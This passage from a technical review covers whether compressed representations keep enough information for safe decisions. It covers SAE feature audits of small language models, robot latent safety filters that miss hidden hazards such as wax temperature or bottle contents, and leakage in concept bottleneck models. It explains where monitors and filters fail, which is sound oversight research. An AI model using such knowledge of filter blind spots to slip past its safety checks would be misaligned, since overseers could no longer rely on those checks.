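*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) derives a similar split for agents that receive a compressed version Z of their goal G along with the current state S. It measures risk by how far the agent's distribution over actions A is from the correct one. The first part of this risk is modelling error, which a perfect model would remove. The second is I(A;G | S,Z), the information about the right action that the full goal would add to S and Z. The risk can reach zero only if the second part is zero. Like the information bottleneck, this measure ignores how severe a mistake is. Li and Shen's gap reflects severity if the stated loss includes it.

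### Three cases that agree in pairs but not as a group

An engineer might look for missing information by checking pairs of situations that compress to the same code. This check can fail when situations have more than one acceptable action, as in an example Li and Shen constructed.

| Situation | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is best in situations 1 and 2, assisting in 1 and 3, and declining in 2 and 3. Each pair of situations therefore shares a best action, but no action is best in all three.

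Randomising helps here, but not enough. Regret is how much more an action loses than the best action available in the same situation. If the controller declines with probability q, assists with probability r and asks with probability p, the regrets in situations 1, 2 and 3 are q, r and p. These add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/3. Choosing each action with probability 1/3 achieves that minimum.

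An engineer doesn't have to check groups of every size. Li and Shen use Helly's theorem, a result from geometry, to prove that with m actions, any group without an acceptable common choice contains a conflict among at most m situations. For a robot that can only go or brake, checking pairs is enough. With three actions and 96 situations, there are 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples to check, which is easy for a computer.

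Average regret can be low despite a conflict if one of the situations is rare. When the three are equally common, the best single choice for all of them has an average regret of 1/3. If situation 3 makes up only 1 per cent of cases, a controller that always asks has an average regret of 0.01, but it makes the worst possible choice every time situation 3 occurs. An overseer concerned with rare hazards should therefore check the largest regret as well as the average.

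Li and Shen found three situations with the same two-feature code in Qwen2.5, but they chose the losses in the table themselves. They also searched for a conflict of this kind in losses from natural-language responses and found one candidate, but it disappeared when they tried new paraphrases, new responses and different instructions for the scoring model. There is no evidence yet of how common such conflicts are outside constructed examples.

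### Auditing two features of SmolLM2

The main evidence from people's judgements concerns SmolLM2-1.7B, another small open model. Li and Shen wrote synthetic situations, each with a policy and some evidence, in areas such as releasing medical records and locking out industrial robots. They trained two SAEs on the same layer from different random starting points. Using situations from 12 policy areas, they ranked each SAE's features by how much each alone could reduce the loss, then gave the controller only the top two.

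Two people rated 528 responses, one for each action in 176 situations, and settled 100 substantial disagreements together. In the loss, safety and following the policy each had 30 per cent of the weight, usefulness and overall quality 15 per cent each, and factual accuracy 10 per cent. The last column gives a 95 per cent lower bound, which Li and Shen calculated by resampling policy areas.

| Situations | SAE | Gap with features only | Gap with features and policy | Lower bound with policy |
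|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 from new policy areas | A | 0.1484 | 0.1166 | 0.0935 |
| 96 from new policy areas | B | 0.1334 | 0.1082 | 0.0901 |
| 80 from the original areas | A | 0.0776 | 0.0345 | 0.0203 |
| 80 from the original areas | B | 0.0990 | 0.0353 | 0.0175 |

In the new areas, the average loss can be as low as about 0.19 with full information, but no lower than about 0.30 with the policy and the features from SAE A. The smaller gaps in the original sample are less reassuring than they look because that sample includes the areas Li and Shen used to choose the features. It also has only 4 situations per policy area, compared with 12 in the new collection, so fewer situations could share both a policy and a code.

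These figures compare ratings, not probabilities of an unsafe response. They could also be somewhat too high. Suppose two actions are equally good in every situation, with a true loss of 0.5, but each rating comes out at random as 0.4 or 0.6. Picking the lower rating each time gives an average of 0.45, because at least one of the two is 0.4 in three cases out of four. Over a large group of situations with the same code, both actions average about 0.5, so the calculation produces a gap of 0.05 where none exists. Resampling policy areas doesn't correct for this. But in 92.7 per cent of the new cases, the action with the best rating was the one the situation called for, so noise probably explains only a small part of the gap.

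Adding features shrinks the gap, which almost vanishes with 32 features, even without the policy. But 32 features may still not be enough in use. With 64 features, all 96 new situations had different codes, and none of those codes had appeared in the fitting data. When every situation has its own code, a lookup table can match any set of ratings, but it can't rate a new situation whose code isn't in the table.

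Two on/off features can produce four codes, and three would be enough to name the best action, so the gaps don't mean that two features are too few. Li and Shen calculated that an unrestricted encoder for the 96 situations would need three codes to keep regret at or below 0.20 in every situation, and two to keep it at or below 0.30. The gaps arose because the selected features divided the situations in the wrong places. When a language model did the scoring and the controller had no policy text, the selected features were barely better in the new areas than randomly chosen ones, with gaps of 0.071 and 0.077 against an average of about 0.077 for the random features.

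The audit also doesn't show where the information was lost. SmolLM2 might never have represented it, the SAE might have dropped it, or it might have been in one of the thousands of features the controller didn't receive or in how strongly a feature was active. An engineer would have to repeat the comparison at each stage to find out.

Li and Shen also found gaps in the other two models. With two features and the policy, the gap was 0.137 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and between 0.033 and 0.056 for Phi-4-mini. Only language models scored these responses, so the results are weaker evidence. On SmolLM2, the automatic losses had a rank correlation of 0.379 with the human ones, and the automatic scores picked the right action in only 36.5 per cent of the new situations. The procedures also differed between models, so the gap sizes can't be used to rank the models.

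### When the rule or the reader changes

Whether a code is decision-sufficient depends on both the code and the loss, so changing either can make it insufficient. The table shows how the delivery robot's "clear / blocked" code performs under three losses. Half the scenes are clear, a quarter are blocked by a box and a quarter are blocked by a person. With full information, the robot could achieve zero loss in every row.

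| Decision | Loss | Best possible with "clear / blocked" |
|---|---|---|
| Go or brake | 1 for a wrong choice | 0 |
| Go, steer round a box or wait for a person | 0.2 for waiting behind a box, 1 for any other mistake | 0.05 |
| Report whether a person was there | 1 for a wrong report | 0.25 |

Under the second rule, the robot does best to wait at every obstacle, which is safe but loses time when the obstacle is a box. The last row describes the situation of an investigator who has only a log of the robot's codes after an incident.

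The loss can matter even when the available actions stay the same. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives the example of two inputs with 0.55 and 0.95 probabilities of "yes". A system can merge them if it only has to name the more likely answer, but not if it has to report the probability.

Suppose a robot's compressed code merges two scenes, one where the probability of a person is 0.05 and one where it is 0.45. If the penalty is 1 for either a missed person or a needless stop, the robot should go in both scenes, so merging them doesn't worsen its decisions. If a new safety rule cuts the penalty for a needless stop to 0.1, the robot should stop at 0.45 but still go at 0.05, for an average loss of 0.0525 if the scenes are equally common. The merged code forces it to act the same way in both, and its better option is to stop, for an average loss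 of 0.075. The code is no longer sufficient, even though the scenes and available actions are the same.

Sevetlidis also tested what information trained encoders keep. In an artificial task, one hidden variable determined which answer was more likely, and a second, with five equally common values, affected only how likely that answer was. The first variable could be decoded almost perfectly from every trained encoder. For the second, a probe was 20 per cent accurate, the same as guessing, when the encoder had been trained to predict the answer through a narrow bottleneck. The probe's accuracy was 31 per cent with a wider code and 48 per cent when a wide encoder had been trained to predict probabilities. It was 35 per cent on a wide, untrained random network, so training on the answer alone had made the second variable harder to decode.

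The pattern was similar in photographs of plants and animals. Sevetlidis took a network trained on general images and found that a linear probe on its activations could identify the biological family 74.6 per cent of the time and the species 46.2 per cent. After further training to identify the family through a 64-number code, accuracy rose to 82.3 per cent for family but fell to 31.5 per cent for species. The size of the code wasn't the main obstacle, because a 64-number code from training on species reached 51.5 per cent for species.

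A code that meets the control standard of Gu and colleagues can likewise represent two possible masses of a robot's leg in the same way if both require the same movements. That is enough for walking, but not for an engineer checking whether the leg is overloaded.

### Blackwell's comparison and state abstraction

In 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell asked the broader question of when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision, whatever the possible actions, losses and prior probabilities. He proved that this is true exactly when someone could imitate the second source by processing the first source's output, adding randomness if necessary.

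The robot's three-way code, "clear / box / person", is at least as good in this sense as either "clear / blocked" or "person / no person", because merging two of its values gives either two-way code. Neither two-way code can be derived from the other. "Clear / blocked" has a loss of 0 for braking and 0.25 for reporting people, while "person / no person" has a loss of 0.25 for braking and 0 for reporting people. In such cases, no ranking is independent of context, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) says of systems that support human judgement. In medicine, for example, which system is better can depend on how probable a disease must be before a doctor treats it.

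Blackwell's criterion would protect an overseer against any future change of rule, but it is too demanding for a compressed code. If a code merges two situations that can both occur, the difference between them will matter for some decision, so a code that matched full information for every decision would have to keep every situation separate. In 1964 the mathematician Lucien Le Cam introduced a measure of how far one source falls short of another, which allows approximate comparisons. Li and Shen's gap measures the shortfall for only one loss and one distribution of situations. Designers who want a code to support several uses have to state the loss for each use and check them all.

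State abstraction is a line of planning research on which situations an agent can merge when its actions also affect what happens next. Depending on the method, merged situations must agree in their rewards and transitions, their values or their best actions. Bisimulation is one of the stricter versions. Li and Shen study a single response, so they don't address how errors build up over a sequence of decisions. They add the possibility of several acceptable actions per situation, which means three situations may have no acceptable action in common even when every pair does. Checking pairs is enough if every situation has exactly one best action and the permitted regret is less than half the smallest regret of a second-best action in any situation.

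Learned codes don't meet these standards automatically. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) proved that one training objective based on mutual information always retains enough information to learn the best policy, and that two others in common use may not. In a simulated environment with image input, insufficient codes could lower an agent's performance. They warn that an objective without the guarantee can do well on simulated benchmarks but fail on a real system with different characteristics.

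## Robot safety systems that cannot represent the hazard

Li and Shen's controller sometimes chose badly because its features left out something about the request. Robots can have the same problem with physical hazards. Some robots have a safety filter, a program that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that look dangerous with a backup action. A filter that works from a latent world model can respond only to hazards that affect the latent state.

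### How a latent safety filter works

Traditional safety filters require an engineer to write equations for the robot's motion and for the states it must avoid. This is practical for a rule like "stay half a metre from the pillar", but nobody can easily write equations for sweets spilling out of a bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced the equations with a latent world model, whose encoder computes the latent state z and whose latent dynamics predict the next one, ẑ′, for an action a. Their filter adds three parts:

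1. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on examples labelled safe or unsafe, gives a negative score if a failure has happened and a positive score otherwise.
2. A value function V(z) estimates the worst score the robot will reach from z onwards if it does its best to avoid failure.
3. A switch lets the proposed action go ahead if V(ẑ′) is above a small threshold. Otherwise the robot takes the action that a backup policy has learned will keep V highest.

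The value function satisfies

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), maxₐ V(ẑ′) }.

Suppose ℓ is 1 while the sweets are in the bag and −1 once they are on the table. If the bag is tipping so fast that every action leads to a spill, V is min{1, −1} = −1, although nothing has spilled yet. If one action would still prevent the spill, V is 1. Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to spill more sweets to learn it.

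In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been wrong. In a run where the red blocks fell, the value function turned negative at step 14, as they began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they were down.

Over 50 runs of this task, a red block fell in 36 per cent of runs without the filter and in 20 per cent with it, and the success rate rose from 64 to 80 per cent. A competing method reduced falls to 22 per cent, but only at a setting where the robot left 70 per cent of runs unfinished.

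Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recorded runs, 150 of which ended in a spill. The arm's policy was trained on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it lifted the open bag by the wrong end and often spilled most of the sweets. The filter reduced safety violations by 63.6 per cent, and all but one of the remaining spills involved less than 5 per cent of the sweets. It did not interfere with a better policy that lifted the bag correctly.

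Switching abruptly to the backup can interrupt the robot's work. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a filter that adjusts actions smoothly had twice the success rate of earlier switching methods.

Even a perfectly trained filter of this kind could guarantee only that the robot will try to avoid failure "in its representation of the world", as Nakamura and colleagues put it. When they trained a world model on data without any right turns, the filter classified a simulated car's failure as unavoidable wherever only a right turn could prevent it. The missing information made that filter too cautious, but missing information about a hazard can make a filter not cautious enough.

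### Wax that is hotter than it looks

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate. The robot's normal policy kept the pan where it was, so a safety filter had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. One version of the filter received only colour images, and another received both colour and thermal images.

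In 20 trials, the version with thermal images always lifted the pan in time to prevent overheating. The version with only colour images failed to do so in 85 per cent of trials.

Both versions had safety labels from the thermal camera, so a lack of labels doesn't explain this. Training used the classifier's errors to adjust the encoder as well as the classifier, which pushed the encoder to represent temperature, but colour images showed little sign of temperature until the wax visibly melted.

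On average, the colour-only filter switched to its backup policy before the wax reached the limit, but the backup policy usually left the pan on the hotplate. In one recorded sequence, the colour-only world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to a violation. If the model predicts that lifting the pan is as dangerous as leaving it, the backup policy will not favour lifting.

Kim and colleagues also built a simulation in which the hidden variable is known exactly. A vehicle heats up while inside a hot region, but colour images show the burn only after it leaves. The filter with infrared images drove the vehicle out before it overheated. The colour-only filter kept it inside, where no burn was visible. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (2025), the project page for the same research, describes this behaviour as avoiding the sight of failure instead of preventing it.

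### A bottle that may be full of rice

In the second hardware experiment, Kim and colleagues had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The filter had to prevent spills. A camera could detect rice on the plate but not inside the bottle, while a touch sensor on the gripper gave some indication of whether the bottle was full.

This filter used a world model to predict the outcome of each short sequence of movements, and a classifier to estimate the highest probability of a spill along the way, instead of a learned value function. The researchers first let the arm spill the rice in 50 trials without intervening, and recorded the predictions. The camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20 per cent for more than half of the movement sequences that caused one. The model with touch made this mistake only once.

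Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an estimation gap, meaning that the observations are not enough to tell whether the robot is violating a safety rule now. The rice problem is a prediction gap, meaning that the observations show a failure once it happens, but the robot can't reliably predict it from them.

### How accuracy hides an estimation gap

To detect an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues measured how much information each sensor's encoded output gives about the safety label Y. They trained a linear probe on the encoder's output and used the probe's errors to calculate the same lower bound on mutual information that Pimentel and colleagues used. Dividing this bound by the entropy of Y gives a share of the possible information, where 0 means the probe removed no uncertainty about the label and 1 means it removed all of it.

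| Task and sensor | Share of possible information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, thermal camera | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

On the wax task, the colour camera's accuracy was 0.870, which a system that always answered "safe" would match if 13 per cent of moments were unsafe. Balanced accuracy also shows the problem, though less clearly than the information score.

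These figures come from a small sample. Kim and colleagues had 40 wax runs for this test and used a tenth of the data, or about four runs, for the final scores. They also needed a thermal camera to label the data, so the diagnostic works only for hazards that someone can measure.

The rice task shows why a prediction gap needs a different test. The colour camera provides 96 per cent of the possible information about whether rice has already spilled, but that doesn't help predict a spill before it happens. Kim and colleagues therefore gave each model three frames, had it predict 16 steps ahead without new images, and compared the predicted safety labels with the real ones.

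Overall scores can hide this gap too. On the rice task, the models' F1 scores, which combine two kinds of classification error, were 0.988 with the camera alone and 0.991 with both camera and touch. But when the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75 per cent of the time. Presumably most of the test cases were easy for both models.

In this test of the wax task, about 10 per cent of outcomes were unsafe. The colour-only model was right 83 per cent of the time, while always answering "safe" would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. Most of the model's errors were false alarms, which is consistent with the backup policy's failure to identify lifting as the safe choice.

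### Extra sensors during training only

Thermal cameras may be too expensive or impractical to fit on every robot. Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the thermal image. After training, the robot needed only a colour camera.

| Filter | Trials in which it lifted the pan | Average thermal reading when it intervened |
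|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 15% | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour, with thermal images in training | 100% | 0.522 ± 0.208 |
| Colour and thermal | 100% | 0.695 ± 0.073 |

The limit of 72°C corresponds to a thermal reading of 0.75. If the scale is linear, the filter with a thermal camera intervened at about 71°C on average, and the filter that had thermal images only during training intervened at about 67°C. The second filter's timing was also almost three times as variable. With that filter, a robot that has to heat wax to 70°C might often stop too early.

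The extra training didn't make the colour images more informative. The encoder's information score was 0.15, no better than the 0.221 of the ordinary colour-only model. The new model seems to have learned that lifting the pan reduces the risk, which helps even a robot that doesn't know the current temperature. Kim and colleagues say their experiments can't show whether the improvement came from a better representation or from better predictions.

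The perfect score for lifting is limited evidence of good judgement, because the robot's normal policy never lifted the pan and a filter that lifted it immediately in every trial would also have scored 100 per cent. The thermal readings are a better measure of how well each filter judged the danger.

### Calibrated caution

For the rice, Kim and colleagues left the world model unchanged and used a method called conformal calibration to adjust the threshold at which the filter stops the pour. For each of the 50 recorded spills, they took the highest spill probability that the model had predicted just before the spill. They then set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of these probabilities. If future spills resemble the recorded ones, a new spill has at most a 12 per cent chance of getting past the filter.

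The filter with touch stopped the arm when the predicted chance of a spill reached a threshold of 24 per cent, but the camera-only filter had to stop it at 2 per cent. Kim and colleagues tested each filter on 50 full and 50 empty bottles.

| Filter | Full bottles poured | Empty bottles poured |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration made the two filters equally safe with full bottles, but the camera-only filter blocked 82 per cent of harmless pours, compared with 40 per cent for the filter with touch. The camera-only filter treated full and empty bottles almost alike, so a filter that ignored the camera and allowed one pour in six at random would have done about as well. Calibration limits how often the robot makes one kind of mistake, but it can't provide the missing information about what is in the bottle.

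The guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same, so it could fail with a heavier bottle, a faster pour or a different kind of grain. Even when it holds, it allows about one spill in eight attempts to pour from a full bottle, which would be unacceptable if the bottle held acid.

### What the camera missed and what the encoder dropped

A low information score, like Li and Shen's audit, doesn't show where the information was lost. Engineers can train a new encoder on the same images if the old one discarded the information, but they need another sensor or a more cautious filter if the camera never recorded it.

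One way to tell these cases apart is to train a separate classifier on the raw images. If it detects the hazard and a comparable classifier on the latent state doesn't, the encoder probably dropped the information. If the raw-image classifier also fails, but one trained on thermal images succeeds, the colour images probably lack the information. The test should include earlier images as well as the current one. A camera can't see the temperature of solid wax, but if the wax started cold, the time it has spent on the hotplate helps indicate how hot it is.

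In the ball-and-block task that Mootz and colleagues studied, the camera does record the hazard. They measure how cautious a filter has to be with a given representation. They group similar latent states and actions into cells, then calculate the overlap, which is the share of safe examples whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If the data contains 100 safe pushes of the ball and 30 of them share a cell with a push that hits the block, the overlap is 30 per cent. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse those 30 safe pushes to stop every collision in the data.

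This minimum doesn't apply to every filter, because a trained classifier can separate examples within a cell unless their latent states are identical. If full and empty bottles have identical latent states before the arm pours, the overlap is 100 per cent, and a filter can prevent every spill only by blocking every pour.

Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to use safety labels: training a classifier on a finished world model, adding the labels to the world model's training, and training a separate safety encoder on the same observations. At the same calibrated miss rate, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap, blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. However, a separate encoder wouldn't help with the wax unless the images contained some trace of the temperature.

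### Filters that respond to uncertainty

A filter could also become more cautious when its world model is unsure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced UNISafe, a filter that does this. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure the robot must avoid. It sets the threshold for strong disagreement using held-out runs similar to the training data.

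The test used a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one, across 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did neither | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe using total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

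UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the ordinary filter, but it intervened far more often and left more runs unfinished. In a simpler driving task, it correctly identified most of an unsafe region that never appeared in the training data. It is therefore useful when the networks can detect that a situation is unfamiliar.

A hidden variable is a different problem because the networks can agree even when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose four networks have been trained on equal numbers of full and empty bottles that look identical. Each correctly predicts a 50 per cent chance of a spill. UNISafe measures disagreement as the uncertainty of the combined prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual ones, which here is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If two networks predicted a 100 per cent chance of a spill and the other two predicted 0 per cent, the result would be 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Seo and colleagues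 use a related measure for continuous predictions, but the subtraction works the same way.

They deliberately subtract the part they attribute to randomness and partial observability, because they want the filter to respond only to a lack of training data. When they didn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, failures fell slightly further, but the arm left 28 per cent of runs unfinished (last row of the table).

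In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe on a change absent from its world model's training data. They trained a model of a simulated car on 1,500 ordinary runs, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and the car hit an obstacle.

The paper's own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next observation. When recent differences are large, the filter searches a wider area around the next predicted latent state and uses the lowest safety value it finds there. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, so the filter intervened early enough to avoid the obstacle.

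The comparison between the two methods came out differently on a real arm that had to throw a tomato into a bin. When the arm jerked the tomato out of its dustpan, UNISafe also prevented many failures, because it detected that the movement was unusual. When the filters received camera images that were ten steps old, the best alternative prevented failure in half as many runs as Cao and Bansal's method. Their method took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others, but was still fast enough to control the arm.

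A filter based on prediction error can respond to a hidden variable only after the variable changes something the encoder represents. The slippery floor changed the car's position, which the camera could see. With an opaque bottle, the prediction error may not rise until the contents spill. With the wax, the predicted and encoded latent states could match closely even though neither included the temperature. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and say that it gives no formal guarantee of safety.

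Another approach is to plan for the worst case without waiting for an error. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes a filter that does this for disturbances to the latent state. The filter improved safety in a task with deterministic physics, where the uncertainty came from partial observation and errors in the world model. Because it considers only changes to the latent state, it might account for wax that visibly melts sooner than expected, but it can't account for a rise in temperature that leaves the latent state unchanged.

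## Designing representations that can be inspected

A safety filter or a probe can use only the information the encoder has kept. Designers can also decide before training what a system must expose. Four designs do this in different ways.

| Design | What determines the action | What an overseer can read | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Scores for a list of named concepts | The scores | Labels for every concept, and often accuracy | Extra information hides in the scores, or the list lacks a concept |
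| Extra training targets | The whole latent state | Predictions of labelled features, or a rebuilt image | Labels, or capacity spent on irrelevant detail | The action doesn't depend on the features |
| Separate record for people | A code made for machines | Images, lists of objects or road layouts kept beside it | Storage and computation | The record and the action depend on different information |
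| General-purpose encoder | A code not trained for the task | Whatever a probe can find in it | Slower networks, sometimes accuracy | General training also leaves things out |

### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, detectors estimate the probability that each concept on a list is present, and a second model computes the decision from those estimates. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of skin cancer. The detectors detect dots or streaks on the skin, which clinicians also look for, and the second model estimates the probability of melanoma. A clinician who sees that a detector has reported streaks by mistake can correct that concept and get a new probability of melanoma.

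For the delivery robot, the list could be "path blocked" and "person present". Together these distinguish all three scenes, so the robot could brake correctly and a safety officer could see from the list whether a person was there. However, someone has to label every concept in the training data, so ten concepts cost ten times as much to label as one.

To measure the effect on accuracy, Skirzyński and colleagues used pictures of cartoon robots of two invented types. They wrote the rule that links body parts to types, so they knew which concepts mattered. An ordinary network correctly classified 88 per cent of the test pictures. A concept bottleneck with the right list of concepts classified 84.5 per cent correctly, partly because its detector for knees did no better than chance. When the researchers replaced the bottleneck's estimates with the true values, accuracy rose to 92 per cent.

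The result was worse when the list had a gap. The true rule depended on whether the feet were pointy or flat, but this time the list named only the six kinds of foot in the training pictures. In the test, 40 per cent of the robots had other kinds of feet, so every foot concept was correctly marked "absent" for them. With all its concepts corrected, the model classified 77 per cent of these robots correctly, compared with 92 per cent of the rest. No correction could help with the other kinds of feet, because the list had no entry for them. The model's overall accuracy was 85.7 per cent, about two points below the ordinary network's.

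How much corrections help also depends on which concepts the corrector misjudges. A simulated expert and a language model each judged about 80 per cent of the concepts correctly. The expert's corrections achieved 42 per cent of the improvement that perfect ones would have brought, and the language model's only 11 per cent. Most of the language model's mistakes were about knees, the concept that needed correcting most often.

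### Information that hides in the scores

Suppose the delivery robot's list has only one concept, "person present". Its detector gives a score of 0.95 for a person, 0.05 for a box and 0.01 for a clear path. All three scores are correct when rounded to yes or no. But if the robot brakes whenever the score is above 0.03, it also brakes for boxes, and so responds correctly in all three cases. Researchers call this leakage, because the score carries information that the concept doesn't.

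*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best rule that uses only the true concepts. The best rule for the robot would be to brake for people and otherwise go, which is right in 75 per cent of scenes. The leakage is therefore 25 percentage points. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses mutual information instead:

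leakage = max{ 0, [I(ĉ;y) − I(c;y)] / H(y) }.

Here ĉ is the score, c is the true concept ("person / no person") and y is the correct action, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The score determines the action completely, so it provides 1 bit of information about the action, whereas the true concept provides 0.31 bits. The leakage is therefore 0.69.

Leakage can make a correction dangerous. If the officer corrects a box's score from 0.05 to its true value of 0, the robot drives into the box.

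Skirzyński and colleagues tested for this by rounding each of the model's scores to yes or no. A model that relied only on the concepts should hardly change. In models whose concept labels or concept lists came from automated tools, rounding reduced accuracy about as much as substituting the true concepts did. In one case, substituting the true concepts reduced accuracy from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent. They saw similar drops on two real datasets.

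Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. It rewards each part of the code, z_j, for predicting its concept, c_j, but doesn't penalise it for carrying anything else. They add a penalty, so that training maximises

log q(y|z) + β Σ log q(c_j|z_j) − γ Σ D_KL( p(z_j|x) ‖ q(z_j|c_j) ).

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second rewards correct concepts. The last term uses D_KL, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, to compare the code computed from the full input x with one predicted from the concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, this pulls z_j towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. The codes for a box and a clear path would both be pulled towards −3, which removes the difference that the leaky robot relied on.

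The table compares models without the penalty to models with a strong one. Some features affect the task but are not on the concept list. The last two columns show the share of uncertainty about these features that the code removes, beyond what the listed concepts already reveal.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, concept bottleneck | Accuracy, strong penalty | Leaked, concept bottleneck | Leaked, strong penalty |
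|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 100.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| CUB (birds) | 77.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 91.6% | 91.1% | 88.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

In the first two datasets, the listed concepts predict the answer poorly. The ordinary concept bottleneck was still right almost every time, so it must have used something else. On the photographs, the strong penalty lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points compared with an ordinary concept bottleneck, and it removed hardly any of the leakage on CIFAR-10.

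The ordinary bottleneck's codes even contained information irrelevant to both the task and the concepts, such as an object's height in the picture. The penalty removed this information at every strength tested.

A milder penalty may not reduce accuracy. On the bird photographs, the weakest version reached 78.3 per cent accuracy, slightly above the ordinary network, though it removed little of the leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also reports that limiting the information in the concepts substantially reduced leakage and produced models more accurate than an opaque one. This can't be expected in general, because a model with a strict bottleneck can't answer a question that its concepts don't cover, as the MPI3D result shows.

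### The case for some leakage

For this reason, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers should allow leakage in a controlled form. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so the input contains information about the answer that even perfect concept scores would lack. In symbols, I(Y;X | C) > 0. The paper proposes giving this information its own place in the representation, where correcting a concept doesn't disturb it.

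One test used bird photographs and a list of only 22 concepts. A strict model identified 47.6 per cent of the species correctly. A model with 500 extra unlabelled numbers in its code identified 73.3 per cent, and its concept scores were almost as good (an AUROC of 93.7 per cent against 93.9).

Models with this much extra room tend to stop responding to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented that by adding a second loss,

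L_int = average of −log P( y | code with every concept set to its true value ).

The additional loss gives the model practice at answering from corrected concepts, and with it, corrections improved the answers again. The second step in both the leaky and the strict model was a weighted sum, so their weights could be compared. For a typical species, the leaky model trained with the additional loss shared 4.3 of its five largest weights with the strict model. Two strict models trained from different starting points shared 4.5, while a leaky model trained without the additional loss shared only 2.0 with the strict one.

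This comparison covers only the largest weights. Five hundred small ones can have a large combined effect, and presumably do here, since accuracy rose by 26 points. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that the strict alternative is much less accurate. But the strict model's answers follow entirely from its concepts, so an overseer can work out why it made a mistake, whereas the leaky model's mistakes may come from the 500 unlabelled numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leaked information might include shortcuts that fail in new conditions.

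### A task where concepts helped

Concepts did much better in a second test by Skirzyński and colleagues, in which models checked images of completed Sudoku grids with handwritten digits. A grid is valid if each of its 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 blocks contains every digit once, which gives 27 natural concepts. The models could pass uncertain grids to a person, but had to be 99 per cent accurate on those they decided themselves.

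The ordinary network decided 2.6 per cent of the grids to this standard, while the basic concept bottleneck decided 79.8 per cent. When a person checked up to three concepts on each uncertain grid, the bottleneck decided 84 per cent. Skirzyński and colleagues think splitting the task made it easier to learn, because the ordinary network had to work out the whole rule at once. The concept bottleneck also had 27 labels per grid to learn from instead of one, so the extra labels may explain part of its advantage.

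A long list is more likely than a short one to contain an error. If each of 27 detectors is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, 24 per cent of grids contain at least one error. If each is wrong 3 per cent of the time, 56 per cent do. With blurrier images, the share that the basic model could decide without help fell to 58.8 per cent, although each detector was only a few percentage points less accurate.

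### Extra training targets

A designer can also leave the latent state unrestricted and train it to predict additional features:

L = L_task + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …

L_task is the ordinary loss. Each other L measures how badly a small predictor predicts one labelled feature from the latent state, and each λ sets how much weight that feature gets.

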